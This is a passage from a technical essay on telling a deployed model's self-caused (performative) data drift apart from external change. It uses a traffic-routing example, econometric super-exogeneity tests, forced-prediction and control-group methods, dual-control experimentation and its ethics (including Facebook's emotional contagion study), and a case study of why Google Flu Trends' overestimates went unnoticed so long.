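The kind of change in the data doesn't show whether the system caused it. WATCH separates a change in the inputs from a change in how outcomes depend on them, but a deployed system can produce either. In Fybish and Susnjak's hospital examples, a triage system may alter which patients arrive, and a readmission model changes how patients' features relate to outcomes because staff act on its warnings. An ageing population also changes which patients arrive, even when no model is in use.

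In the music-streaming example, mistaking a database fault for a change in behaviour gave a poor estimate of the model's accuracy. Leest and colleagues found that the reverse mistake produced larger errors. When users' behaviour had changed, a method that assumed a database fault gave estimates of the F1-score that were off by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change in accuracy. When both the database and users' behaviour had changed, that method was off by 0.36 and the reweighting method by 0.11, while assuming no change was off by 0.06.

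Their remedy is to record faults in the data pipeline directly instead of inferring them from the data. But they treat all change in the population as one mechanism, so the method can't distinguish users whom the service drove away from users who left for other reasons. The routing operator has a similar problem, because the system's log records exactly what advice it gave and when, but not what drivers would have done without it.

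### Tests based on past policy changes

The log can still help if the operator has changed the advice policy in the past. In response to the Lucas critique, economists developed tests for this situation that check whether a relation estimated under one policy still holds under another.

Suppose drivers' compliance falls by 1 percentage point for each minute today's detour exceeds the usual one, and by 3 points for each minute added to the usual detour, because drivers come to expect long detours. Only the first number can be estimated from data collected under a single policy. If the operator then lengthens the average detour by 5 minutes, the relation estimated from those data predicts a fall of 5 points, but compliance falls by 15.

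In general, if z is today's detour and m is the average that drivers expect, compliance is

y = a + βm + γ(z − m) + noise.

When m changes, the relation between y and z shifts by (β − γ) times the change. Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard introduced the term *super exogeneity* in 1983 for the case with no such shift. Here it requires that β equals γ and that the relation's parameters stay the same when the policy changes. In 1993, Engle and Hendry built tests that add estimates of the changing mean and variance of z to the relation. If these estimates help to explain y, the relation has changed.

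Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, propose a version that finds the dates of the policy changes itself:

1. Model z from past data, with an extra variable for every single date, added in batches. Keep the dates whose variables are statistically significant.
2. Add the variables for those dates to the relation between y and z.
3. Test whether they jointly improve the fit. If they do, the relation shifted when the policy did.

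The simulations used a relation with γ = 2 and a policy change that affected the last 50 of 300 observations, or the last 20 of 100. Both stages used a 2.5% significance level. The table gives the share of simulations in which the test detected the failure.

| Shift in the average of z, in standard deviations | 300 observations, β = 0.75 | 300 observations, β = 1.75 | 100 observations, β = 0.75 | 100 observations, β = 1.75 |
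|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| 2 | 72% | 6% | 11% | 3% |
| 3 | 100% | 37% | 76% | 11% |
| 4 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 42% |

With 100 days of data, the test is therefore of little use unless the operator has changed the policy drastically. The average also has to change. In another of their simulations, every coefficient in a model changed greatly but the long-run averages stayed the same, and a standard test at the 1% level detected the change in less than 13% of cases. An operator who gives some drivers longer detours and others shorter ones, with the same average, would probably not detect the drivers' reaction with this test.

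Low power may explain why few tests supported the Lucas critique even though most researchers in economics accepted it. *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Lindé, 2001) applied the super exogeneity test to a simulated economy in which the critique mattered, and concluded that the test could not detect this in small samples. *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006) simulated a different economy, in which the central bank begins to respond more strongly to inflation. Each of the 20,000 simulations had 82 quarters of data before the change and 61 after it. At a 5% significance level, the test detected the failure in 2% of simulations for output and 9% for inflation. The rate for output is below the 5% false alarm rate expected if nothing had changed.

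The test did so badly partly because it assumes that the noise is the same before and after the change, whereas the new policy more than halved it. After Lubik and Surico corrected for this, the detection rates rose to 11% for output and 46% for inflation. With 150 quarters of data on each side of the change, the corrected rate for inflation reached 76%, but the rate for output stayed at 11%. A negative result from a test like this is therefore only weak evidence that the policy left behaviour unchanged.

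A positive result can mislead as well. If the operator lengthened the detours in the week the festival began, the festival would shift the relation just as the detours changed, and the test could attribute the shift to the detours. The result can also depend on the test's settings. Hendry and Santos applied their test to British demand for money from 1964 to 1989. When the first step kept ten dates, the test did not reject super exogeneity, but when a looser criterion kept 37, it narrowly rejected it.

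### Forced predictions

The operator can avoid such coincidences by changing the system's actions deliberately, on a schedule that has nothing to do with outside events. CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, the method of Gower-Winter and colleagues, does this with a classifier. Take a lender whose approvals may attract more applicants of the same kind. The method has three stages:

1. Split applicants into groups by one feature, such as income. Predict "will repay" for one group and "will default" for the other, whatever the lender's model would have predicted. After a fixed number of cases, called a trial, swap the predictions, and keep alternating.
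2. In each trial, compare a window of cases at the start with a window at the end. For each class, compute how the density of cases changed where the forced prediction was right, and how it changed where it was wrong.
3. After the last trial, compare the two sets of changes with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the values together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a detection.

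If approvals attract similar applicants, a group should grow during the trials in which it gets approvals and not during the others. A recession may also change the mix of applicants, but there is no reason to expect that change to follow the alternating predictions.

Gower-Winter and colleagues simulated the feedback because they knew of no real dataset with confirmed performative drift. Each time a prediction matched a chosen target, similar cases became slightly more common or, in a self-defeating version, slightly rarer. They ran 50 repetitions for each setting on streams of 100,000 cases, usually with 1,000 cases per trial and windows of 100. In the self-defeating version, which is closer to the case of drivers who lose trust in advice, the detection rate was 94% to 100% for the two strongest levels of feedback and 50% for the next. At the weakest level it was 4%, lower than the 10%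 rate with no feedback at all.

Longer trials gave the feedback more time to build up and raised the detection rate. Sudden external changes did little harm unless they came more than once per trial. A slow external change could make the method give a wrong result if it moved a cluster of cases from one group to the other within a trial. An outside rhythm could do the same if its period matched that of the predictions, which alternate regularly.

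Across all the experiments, the method reported performative drift in 0% to 20% of runs that had none. The rate should be at most about 2%, because the method tests each of two classes at the 1% significance level, though Gower-Winter and colleagues consider the results promising. The higher rates may arise because both sets of changes come from the same windows, while the Mann-Whitney test assumes independent samples. An operator using the current method could not treat a single detection as strong evidence of performative drift.

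The method also needs control of many decisions. The detection rate fell from 100% to 58% when a classifier that caused drift of its own handled a quarter of the cases, and to 4% when it handled half. With a finer checkerboard, the rate stayed at 100% when the classifier handled a quarter of the cases but fell to 12% at half. The classifier soon brought the simulated population to a stable state, which left no more drift to detect. By the same logic, this test would find no drift if it began after compliance had settled at 50%. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest starting with forced predictions only and handing cases over to the model gradually.

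People may also respond too slowly for short trials. With 1,000 drivers an hour, a trial of 1,000 cases lasts one hour, but drivers may need weeks to lose trust. A hundred trials of one week each would take almost two years. The method also runs its test only once, at the end of the stream, so an operator who wanted to use it as a live monitor would have to correct for repeated testing, perhaps by replacing the Mann-Whitney test with a test based on betting.

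### Drivers left without advice

The system can act on only some people instead of alternating its actions over time. The operator picks 5% of drivers at random and gives them no advice. If their behaviour changes as much as everyone else's, the cause probably lies outside the system.

In the routing example, a driver who gets no advice has no compliance to measure. The operator can instead give each driver in the comparison group no advice for a month, then a single recommendation to measure compliance. Suppose compliance was 60% in both groups at first, and is now 50% among regularly advised drivers and 57% in the comparison group. Outside events then account for about 3 points of the fall among regularly advised drivers, and experience with the advice accounts for about 7.

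This comparison can take roughly four hours of traffic. To distinguish 50% from 60% with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the operator needs about 200 measurements from rested drivers and 3,800 from the others. Shared news, which made detection take months in the earlier calculations, reaches both groups on the same day and cancels out if it affects them equally. But the operator has to set up the rested group before trust declines, because resting drivers for a month after they have lost trust shows only whether trust recovers.

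The group also reduces the safety margin. The 50 unadvised drivers an hour all stay on the bridge, so the 550 detours that the proof requires must all come from the other 950. This raises the required compliance from 55% to 57.9%, so a fall to 57%, which the proof would otherwise allow, now breaks it.

### When drivers influence each other

The comparison assumes that advising one driver has no effect on another. Violations of this assumption, which statisticians call *interference*, are common in social systems. For example, rested drivers may hear from advised ones that the detour is slow. If their compliance falls from 60% to 54% as a result, the operator sees a gap of 4 points between the groups and blames outside events for the other 6, although the system caused the whole fall. If all the rested drivers hear that the detour is slow, both groups comply at 50%, the gap disappears, and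 the operator concludes that the drift is external when it is entirely performative.

Interference can also exaggerate an effect. Because advised drivers leave the bridge, unadvised drivers cross it faster than they would if nobody had advice. Comparing the two groups' journey times would therefore overstate how much time drivers lose by following the advice.

One remedy is to randomise whole towns, so that most of the people who influence each other get the same treatment. Each day of data then provides much less information, because each town has its own news and the daily swings no longer cancel. With the earlier daily variance of 0.048, it would take about 75 days to distinguish 50% from 60% with one advised town and one rested town, or about eight days with ten of each. Both figures assume that the towns differ only from day to day. A lasting difference between two towns would look like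 an effect of the advice, and more days of data would not remove it.

The operator can also measure the interference by varying the share of advised drivers from district to district. Suppose rested drivers comply at 59% where the system advises one driver in ten, and at 54% where it advises nine in ten. If the operator chose the districts at random and there are enough of them, the 5-point gap estimates how much distrust spreads to people who get no advice. This works only if drivers talk mostly with others in their own district. A radio report about the slow detour reaches every district, so it lowers compliance in all of them without creating a gap.

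## Should the system experiment on people to check its model?

Forced predictions and unadvised comparison groups both treat some people differently to learn something. A system can also do this in its everyday work by choosing actions partly for what they will reveal. Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control engineer, named this idea *dual control* in 1960–61, because an action both steers the controlled system and shows how it responds. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that an adaptive controller uses only past observations, while a dual controller also accounts for future ones.

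Engineers who experiment on a machine usually risk only some wear or a less steady output, but when a system experiments on people, the people themselves bear the harm, often without knowing it.

### Caution and probing over two months

Suppose compliance has fallen to 50%, and the operator wants to bring it back to 60% by paying drivers a small credit for each trip on which they follow the advice. A credit of u euros raises compliance by βu percentage points. The operator doesn't know β, but the best estimate is b = 5 points per euro, with a standard deviation of 2.5 (variance v = 6.25). Each month's compliance figure also contains noise with a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the earlier 30-day averages.

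The operator sets one credit this month and another next month, and wants compliance to rise by 10 points in both. A smaller rise overloads the bridge and a larger one wastes money, so let the cost of a month be the squared miss. Leaving out the noise, its expected value is

(10 − bu)² + vu².

There are three ways to choose the first credit:

- *Certainty equivalence* treats the estimate as exact. The credit is 10/5 = €2, and the expected cost is 25.
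- *Caution* minimises the whole expression, which gives u = 10b/(b² + v) = €1.60 and an expected cost of 20. The credit is smaller because a large one magnifies any error in the estimate of β.
- *Probing* also counts what this month's result will be worth next month. A larger credit has an effect that stands out more clearly from the noise. After a first credit of u₁, the variance of β falls to v′ = 16v/(16 + u₁²v), where 16 is the variance of the noise.

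If b′ is next month's estimate of β, the best first credit minimises

(10 − bu₁)² + vu₁² + E[100v′/(b′² + v′)],

where the last term is the expected cost of a cautious choice next month. The minimum is at about €1.66, so probing adds only six cents to the cautious credit, and it lowers the expected total cost by less than 1%. But if the second credit has to stay in force for a year, the last term counts twelve times. The best first credit is then about €2.28, more than under certainty equivalence, and the saving is about 8%. Experiments are worth more when their results guide many later decisions.

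The operator could also learn by varying the credit at random. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) compared random variation with dual control in a simulation of 100 steps. Random variation led to slightly better control in the later phase, but not by enough to make up for worse control in the first phase. Dual control, which aimed its probing at the parameters that mattered, performed best over the whole simulation.

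### What a single action cannot reveal

Suppose the routing system only ever recommends 10-minute detours, and 60% of drivers comply. In the designers' model, compliance is 70% minus one percentage point for each minute of detour. Then drivers become less patient, and compliance becomes 90% minus three percentage points for each minute. Both formulas give 60% at 10 minutes, so the compliance rate stays the same and no detector can find the change, however many drivers it observes.

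The change appears when a road closure forces the system to recommend 15-minute detours. The old formula gives 55% compliance, just enough for the proof to hold. Actual compliance is 45%, so the bridge carries 550 cars an hour, 100 above its limit.

*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) studies a controller facing an adversary who picks both the disturbances and the unknown parameters. It assumes that the system's behaviour without input is known, but that the input's effect is unknown and can be learned only by using the input. The optimal controller adds a random term to its actions until it has enough data, then stops randomising and treats its estimates as certain. This works because the input's effect stays the same. If drivers can become less patient at any time, a system that has stopped varying its advice will not detect the change.

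### Learning that stops at a wrong belief

Even a system that varies its actions can settle on one from which it learns nothing. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) analyses a seller who offers a price to one customer after another and knows that one of two demand models is true, but not which. In the paper's linear example, the probability of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p in the first model and 0.8 − 0.3p in the second. The best price is 0.78 in the first and 1.33 in the second.

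The seller updates the probability of each model after every customer and charges the price with the highest expected revenue. If the second model's probability reaches 0.67, that price is 1.00, at which both models give a 50% chance of a sale. Neither a sale nor a refusal then changes the seller's belief, so the seller charges 1.00 forever, although 1.00 is not the best price in either model.

Harrison and colleagues prove that in the linear case the seller's belief can't jump over this point. A seller who starts at 50–50 is certain to end up there if the second model is true. If the first is true, their formula gives a 50% chance of the same outcome. They found similar traps in most of the other demand models they tried.

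Occasional experiments remove the trap. In one version, the seller charges a different, informative price whenever the belief comes close to 0.67. With the best settings, the average loss over 2,000 customers equaled the ideal revenue from about four of them. When the experimental price was 1.00, from which the seller learns nothing, the loss equaled the ideal revenue from 144. Keskin and Zeevi (2014) found a similar trap and remedy for sellers who estimate demand by least squares.

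These sellers had the true model on their list. A routing system whose models all omit drivers' memory of slow trips could settle on a wrong belief even while it experiments.

### Experiments when behaviour keeps changing

Keskin and Zeevi's *Chasing Demand* studies pricing when the demand curve changes over time. Demand at price p is α + βp plus noise, and both parameters can change in any pattern as long as their squared changes add up to at most B. Compared with a seller who always knows the current curve, every pricing policy has a worst-case loss over T periods that is at least proportional to B^(1/3) T^(2/3).

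The proof spreads many small changes in demand over the whole period. Each is so small that the seller loses about as much by looking for it as by missing it. Demand that changes in occasional bursts is easier to handle because the seller can detect a burst and start learning again.

When demand changes smoothly, the recommended approach is to test on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for an alarm. The seller charges each of two test prices once every n periods, where n is at least 2T^(1/3) and T is the total number of periods, and estimates demand only from tests in the last n² periods. Over 1,000 days, this could mean two test days in every 20, with estimates based on tests from the last 400 days. Over a million days, the share of test days could fall from 10% to 1%, but their number would rise from 100 to 10,000. The loss from this schedule grows at a rate of T^(2/3), and no policy can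 achieve a slower rate.

Moderate experimentation may be a poor compromise. *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* (1999) finds two regimes for a seller facing changing demand. In one, the seller experiments heavily and tracks demand well. In the other, the seller experiments moderately, tracks demand poorly and eventually becomes trapped in a narrow range of actions.

These results are about revenue, which a seller can lose today and recover next month. A safety specification usually does not allow later good performance to offset an earlier violation. A quiet month on the bridge does not make up for an hour of dangerous overloading, so the best schedule for a seller may be unacceptable for the routing system.

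### How much would a central bank gain?

Central banks face the same choice, because changes in policy reveal how the economy responds. *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate* (Wieland, 1998) models a bank that is unsure of the natural rate of unemployment and the trade-off between unemployment and inflation. The best policy usually combined caution with some experimentation, and was less aggressive than if the bank had ignored its uncertainty. The exceptions came when uncertainty was very high and inflation was close to its target. The two-month example has the same pattern, with a best first credit between €1.60 and €2.

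In *Monetary Policy, Parameter Uncertainty and Optimal Learning* (1999), Wieland simulated the kind of uncertainty that followed German reunification. A policy that separated learning from control could leave money growth and inflation too high for a long time, as happened in Germany. Optimal learning reduced this risk and stabilised the economy significantly better.

Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005), in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, found much smaller gains. They used two models that fitted US data from 1948 to 1963 almost equally well. In the first, named after Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, higher inflation lowers unemployment even if people expect it. In the second, named after Robert Lucas, only unexpected inflation does, so planned inflation brings no benefit. They compared a policymaker who chose inflation partly to find out which model was right with one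 who learned from the data but never experimented on purpose. The table shows the median number of quarters it took for each policymaker's probability for the first model to come within 0.01 of the truth, when unemployment started at its natural rate.

| True model | Initial probability of the first model | With experiments | Without experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson–Solow | 1% | 247 | 267 |
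| Samuelson–Solow | 50% | 39 | 45 |
| Lucas | 50% | 87 | 93 |
| Lucas | 99% | 97 | 107 |

Across all cases, experiments shortened the median wait by about 10%, or two years. A policymaker who did not experiment learned nearly as fast, because random shocks and ordinary policy moved inflation anyway.

A policymaker who began almost certain of Lucas's model when it was wrong had the longest wait, over 60 years. Because of that belief, the policymaker kept planned inflation near zero, so policy hardly ever produced data that could correct the mistake. Experiments also helped more when the policymaker cared more about inflation and ordinary policy varied it less, although the gain shrank again when that concern became extreme. By this logic, deliberate tests are most useful to a system that gives nearly the same advice every day.

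Cogley and colleagues acknowledge that a policymaker with broader and vaguer doubts would find learning much harder. A later paper, *Robustness and US Monetary Policy Experimentation* (2008), considers a policymaker who fears that both the models and the probabilities attached to them are wrong. These two fears affect the best policy differently, so there is no simple rule for whether a doubtful policymaker should experiment more or less.

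### Testing a few drivers

Recent work on change detection also lets the detector choose its data. In *FAST*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) study a monitor that can read only a few locations at a time, and test it on a wildfire. The monitor has to divide its readings between places that already look suspicious and places where a change might otherwise go unseen. They prove that the worst-case delay is at least about ln γ / I\*, where I\* is the largest divergence that any permitted choice of locations offers. This is the earlier limit on detection speed, with the best available choice of data in place of fixed data. However, their monitor only chooses where to look, while a routing system has to act on drivers to get the data it needs.

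Suppose the system recommends a 15-minute detour to a small random share of drivers and a 10-minute detour to everyone else. Before drivers become less patient, compliance should be 5 points lower among the tested drivers. Afterwards, the gap is 15 points. News that affects both groups equally again cancels out, so it does not slow detection. With 10,000 drivers a day and γ = 10,000 days, the first-order delays are as follows.

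| Share of drivers tested | Tests per day | Delay | Extra driving time per day before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | no detection | none |
| 0.2% | 20 | 18 days | 0.9 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 4 days | 4.6 hours |
| 5% | 500 | within a day | 23 hours |

Each tested driver who complies drives for five more minutes and travels farther, which slightly raises their risk of an accident. The operator has to run these tests every day, perhaps for years, to be ready for a change that may never happen.

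Stronger tests are more efficient but less fair. With 20-minute detours, the old formula gives 50% and the new one 30%, so the divergence is about four times as large. A quarter as many tests would be enough, and total extra driving would fall by about half, but each tested driver who complied would lose ten minutes instead of five.

The safety proof must also hold during the tests. If none of the tested drivers comply, testing 5% of drivers reduces the safety margin as much as leaving 5% without advice. Testing 1% raises the compliance required of the others only from 55% to 55.6%.

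### Consent and the Facebook experiment

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether emotions spread through social networks. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks*. Facebook left out some of the friends' posts that contained positive words for one group, and some that contained negative words for another. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations.

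The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts, but nobody had told these users about the experiment or let them decline. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out, though it noted that the US rules on human research did not bind Facebook as a private company.

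Defenders of the study replied that Facebook's software already decided which posts people saw, and that the company changed it often without measuring the effect on anyone's mood. They argued that an experiment on some users is better than an unexamined change for all of them. This argument is persuasive when a system would otherwise apply an untested action to everyone. It is weaker for the 15-minute detours, because drivers would get them only during a road closure if there were no tests.

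Economists have raised a similar objection to experiments with monetary policy. Cogley and colleagues quote Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, who rejected experiments on a real economy done only to improve economists' estimates. Lucas thought economists should gain some confidence in the parts of a programme before running it "at the expense of our neighbors". Cogley and colleagues suggest that both men may have doubted that policymakers had the right models to choose between. They add that good experiments are hard to design and that many poor ones do worse than not experimenting.

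The routing operator could test only drivers who agree to it. But drivers who volunteer probably trust the system more than others do, so their compliance may stay high while everyone else's falls. Some of the risk also falls on people who never agreed to the test, such as residents along the detours and drivers who cross the bridge without using the system.

### Experiments that change what they measure

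A test can cause performative drift. If the operator tests 5% of trips at random, a daily commuter gets a needlessly long detour about once every 20 trips and may trust the advice less. Testing the same few drivers every time would protect the rest, but those few would soon stop responding like ordinary drivers.

Publicity about the tests could do more damage than the tests themselves. People protested against Facebook's experiment more than two years after it took place, when they read about it. If a newspaper reported that the routing system deliberately sends some drivers on slow roads, compliance might fall below 55% across the town, which would invalidate the proof that the tests were meant to check. Keeping the tests secret only postpones this risk, and it rules out informed consent.

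Drivers can also game an experiment. In the two-month example, a first credit of €1.66 should raise compliance by about 8 points, and the cautious credit for the second month would then be about €1.79. If compliance rises by only 2 points, the operator concludes that drivers respond weakly and raises the second credit to about €2.50. One driver among thousands can't cause this, but drivers who coordinate through an app could comply less for a month and collect the higher credit afterwards. The operator would also end up with a wrong estimate of β.

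One compromise is to announce that tests take place, publish their limits and let drivers opt out, but not reveal which trips are tests. Drivers then can't easily behave differently on test trips, though a group could still hold back on every trip.

The operator can reduce the need for tests by using variation that occurs anyway, as the central bank without experiments did. Road closures change the length of detours, but a wrong model does the most harm during a closure on a busy weekday. The operator can schedule a test for when the bridge has room. On a Sunday with 700 drivers an hour, it could test 10% of them, and the bridge would carry only 322 cars an hour even if every tested driver ignored the advice. One Sunday would be enough to detect the loss of patience, so the delay would be at most about a week if weekday commuters had changed in the same way as Sunday drivers.

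## Why was the failure of Google Flu Trends recognised so late?

Google Flu Trends was a public website that estimated flu levels in a population from people's Google searches. It opened in November 2008, later covered more than two dozen countries, and closed in August 2015. It was a social model because it relied on people with flu searching in much the same way from year to year, but it was never verified, since Google had not proved it safe for any purpose.

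Google Flu Trends was unusually easy to check for errors, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published official figures one to two weeks after Google's estimates, and anyone could compare the two. The estimates were too high almost every week from August 2011, but the problem became widely known only in February 2013.

### From search terms to doctor visits

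Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how they built the original US model:

1. For each week from 2003 to 2008, they counted how often people typed each of the 50 million most common queries, and divided each count by the total number of searches.
2. They tested every query on its own to see how closely it followed the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, which the CDC reported for nine regions.
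3. They ranked the queries and added them together from the top. The fit to held-out data was best with the first 45.
4. They fitted one equation to 1,152 data points, which came from 128 weeks in each of the nine regions:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

Here P is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of all searches that are for any of the 45 queries, ε is the error, and logit(x) means ln(x/(1 − x)). Over 42 later weeks of data, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

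The equation does not account for why people search. If β₁ is about 1, doubling the number of flu searches roughly doubles the estimate, whether the searchers are ill or have only read about flu. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that panic among healthy people could exaggerate the estimates.

With 50 million candidate queries, some will match the flu figures by chance or because they also peak in winter. Of the next 55 queries on the list, 19 had nothing to do with flu, including some about high school basketball. The 1,152 data points gave limited protection against such matches because they covered only four winters.

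### From the missed pandemic to the closure

In late April 2009, a new flu strain, H1N1, caused an outbreak in Queens, New York, and flu-like illness soon rose across much of the country. Google's national estimates stayed below the normal level from May to August. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, calculated that the model had captured 3% of the doctor visits for flu-like illness above the level expected without an epidemic. Health officials noticed quickly, because their local figures differed from Google's. In New York City's emergency departments, flu-like illness peaked at 14.3% of visits, while Google's estimate for the state peaked at 1.4%.

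Google launched a revised model on 24 September 2009. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, explain that searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia had made up 48% of the original model's search volume, and that people made fewer of these searches during the pandemic. The new model used about 160 queries, mostly about flu symptoms, and the share of queries containing the word "flu" rose from 14% to 72%. The new queries were more directly about flu, but they may also have made the model more sensitive to news, because healthy people who read about flu are likely to type that word.

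The revised model followed the autumn wave fairly well. On 19 August 2011, Cook and colleagues at Google and the CDC published their conclusion that both models had "performed well", and said that annual updates would continue. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) report in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that the Flu Trends estimate was above the CDC's figure in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013.

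In the first week of 2012, Google estimated that 2.86% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, about 65% more than the official 1.74%. The errors were much larger in the 2012–13 season, when Google's estimate peaked at 10.6%, three weeks after the official figure had peaked at 6.1%. The journal *Nature* reported the discrepancy on 13 February 2013.

Google revised the model again that autumn. The estimates were still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and their peak for the season was about 30% above the CDC's. On 20 August 2015, in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*, Google announced that it would stop maintaining the public site and let research institutions build their own models from the data. Google told MobiHealthNews (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*) that the closure did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data's accuracy.

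### High correlation with the wrong scale

Olson and colleagues measured fit by R², the share of the variation in one series that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. The original model's national R² fell from 0.91 in the period used to build the model to 0.64 afterwards. In New York, it fell from 0.89 to 0.03.

Within each outbreak, however, the national fit stayed high even when the estimates were badly wrong. In the table, excess illness is the sum of the weekly percentages of doctor visits above the expected level.

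| Outbreak | Official excess | Google's excess | Google's as a share of the official excess | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 0.91 |
| Autumn 2009 | 59.2 | 43.8 | 74% | 0.98 |
| 2012–13 season | 27.3 | 73.2 | 268% | 0.90 |

R² depends on whether two series rise and fall together, so doubling every estimate would leave it unchanged. A few weeks of data can also affect it heavily. When Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense media attention and started a month earlier, they found a correlation of only 0.29 for the first wave of the pandemic.

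### News, search changes and unused data

In *Google Disease Trends*, Copeland, Romano and colleagues at Google blame news coverage for the failure. Their software removed sudden surges in a query, because surges after a news story usually last three to seven days. In 2012–13, some flu searches stayed unusually high all season, and the software did not remove them. Their explanation fits the timing, since the flu season was severe and New York State declared a health emergency in January 2013.

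Lazer and colleagues doubt that news was the main cause. They point out that the 2009 model performed relatively well during heavy press coverage of bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. They also note that the 2012–13 coverage can't explain the 65% error a year earlier. The bird flu comparison is weak, because Google fitted the 2009 model to data from that period. Autumn 2009 is better evidence, because the model was already running live and its estimates were too low.

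Google was also changing its search engine. In June 2011, it announced that it had begun suggesting related searches, which could lead someone with a general question about flu to look for treatments. In February 2012, it announced that it was listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever. Lazer and colleagues argue that such changes probably caused part of the error. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors, and the June 2011 announcement came about two months before the 108 weeks began. This evidence is circumstantial, and outsiders could not test the explanation properly because Google kept the list of queries secret.

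The error persisted partly because the model did not use the latest official figures. One week's error helped to predict the next week's, so Google could have corrected for it. In the 30 weeks after the 2013 revision, the model's average error was 0.211 percentage points. Lazer and colleagues reduced it to 0.085 with a model that added CDC figures from earlier weeks, Google's recent errors and the time of year. The national improvement could be due to chance, but the improvement across the ten regions was statistically significant.

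Retraining alone would not have been enough. Copeland and colleagues retrained the same model on data up to 2012 and applied it to the worst week, in January 2013. The retrained model estimated 8.21%, compared with 10.56% from the live model and an official figure of 4.52%, so retraining removed about 39% of the error.

### Little sign of a response to the estimates

Most of the drift was external, meaning that the flu estimates did not cause it. News about a severe flu season does not depend on what Flu Trends estimates, and neither does a redesign of the search page, even though Google ran both the search page and Flu Trends.

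There is one documented case of people changing their searches in response to Flu Trends. When the system launched in 2008, the *New York Times* printed an example of a query that the model used, and Copeland and colleagues saw searches for it rise immediately. People were reacting to publicity about the model's inputs, and the reaction affected only that query.

Press coverage of the estimates may also have pushed up later ones by prompting readers to search for flu. On 10 January 2013, for example, Dice's *Google Flu Trends Indicates High Sickness Levels Across U.S.* reported that Google's map showed "intense" or "high" flu activity in virtually all of the country. Nobody has measured this effect, and it was probably small compared with the effect of ordinary flu news. The case is therefore better evidence about detection than about performative drift.

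### When a simple test could have raised the alarm

Suppose a bettor starts with one unit in the week of 21 August 2011. Every week she puts 90% of her wealth on the model's estimate being too high and 10% on it being too low, at even odds. An overestimate multiplies her wealth by 1.8 and an underestimate by 0.2. If the model is unbiased and its errors are independent, each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Her wealth is then a test martingale, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

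After eight overestimates in a row, she has 1.8⁸, or about 110. The eighth week ended on 15 October 2011, and the official figure for it came out within about two weeks. The alarm could therefore have come by the end of October, more than 15 months before the report in *Nature*.

The eight weeks without an overestimate might have delayed her. In the worst case, all eight would have come first and cut her wealth to about 2.6 millionths of a unit. Thirty overestimates would then have taken it past 100 units in week 38, in May 2012. So if the errors were independent, the alarm would have come before the disastrous 2012–13 season whatever the order of the weeks.

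Choosing the right week for a bettor to start requires hindsight, but an e-detector avoids this by adding a new bettor every week. Even with an average run length (the mean time to a false alarm) of at least 520 weeks, or ten years, ten overestimates in a row are enough to set off its alarm.

The assumption of independent errors is a more serious problem. Suppose an unbiased model's error has the same sign as the previous week's error 90% of the time. The chance that eight given weeks are all overestimates is then 24% (0.5 × 0.9⁷), compared with 0.4% if errors are independent. The bet also stops being fair. After an overestimate, the next bet multiplies her wealth by 1.64 on average (0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so a large fortune is no longer strong evidence of bias. A run of overestimates would have to last 39 weeks, until May 2012, before its probability fell below 1%.

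An alarm in October 2011 would have been easy to dismiss for other reasons. The CDC's *2011-2012 Influenza Season Week 43 ending October 29, 2011* describes flu activity as low and all its data as preliminary. Small overestimates in a quiet season matter little, and revisions to the data could have reversed some of them. The bet also doesn't depend on the size of the error, so it can't distinguish a small bias from a 65% overestimate. A bet on errors larger than some tolerance would have raised an alarm later but been more useful. Delphi's *Google Flu Trends* archives the weekly estimates from 2003 to 2015, so anyone can try such bets on the real sequence.

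### Why nobody acted sooner

On these calculations, statistical uncertainty might justify a delay of two to nine months. The actual delay was nearly 18 months, and much of the rest came from how Google ran the project. Its engineers evaluated the model after every flu season, so an error that began in August could go without a formal review until the following spring. Their spike detectors ran continuously, but they checked for sudden surges in searches and did not compare the estimates with the official figures.

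The reviews also used lenient measures. Copeland and colleagues write that they judged accuracy mainly by when the season started and peaked, and generally treated the number of cases as secondary. They reported errors in percentage points, which made the 2011–12 season look acceptable. There was so little flu that winter that the error in the first week of 2012 was 1.13 points, about a fifth of the error a year later. Despite the promise of annual updates, they kept the 2009 model until 2013 because it had performed well in the years after 2009.

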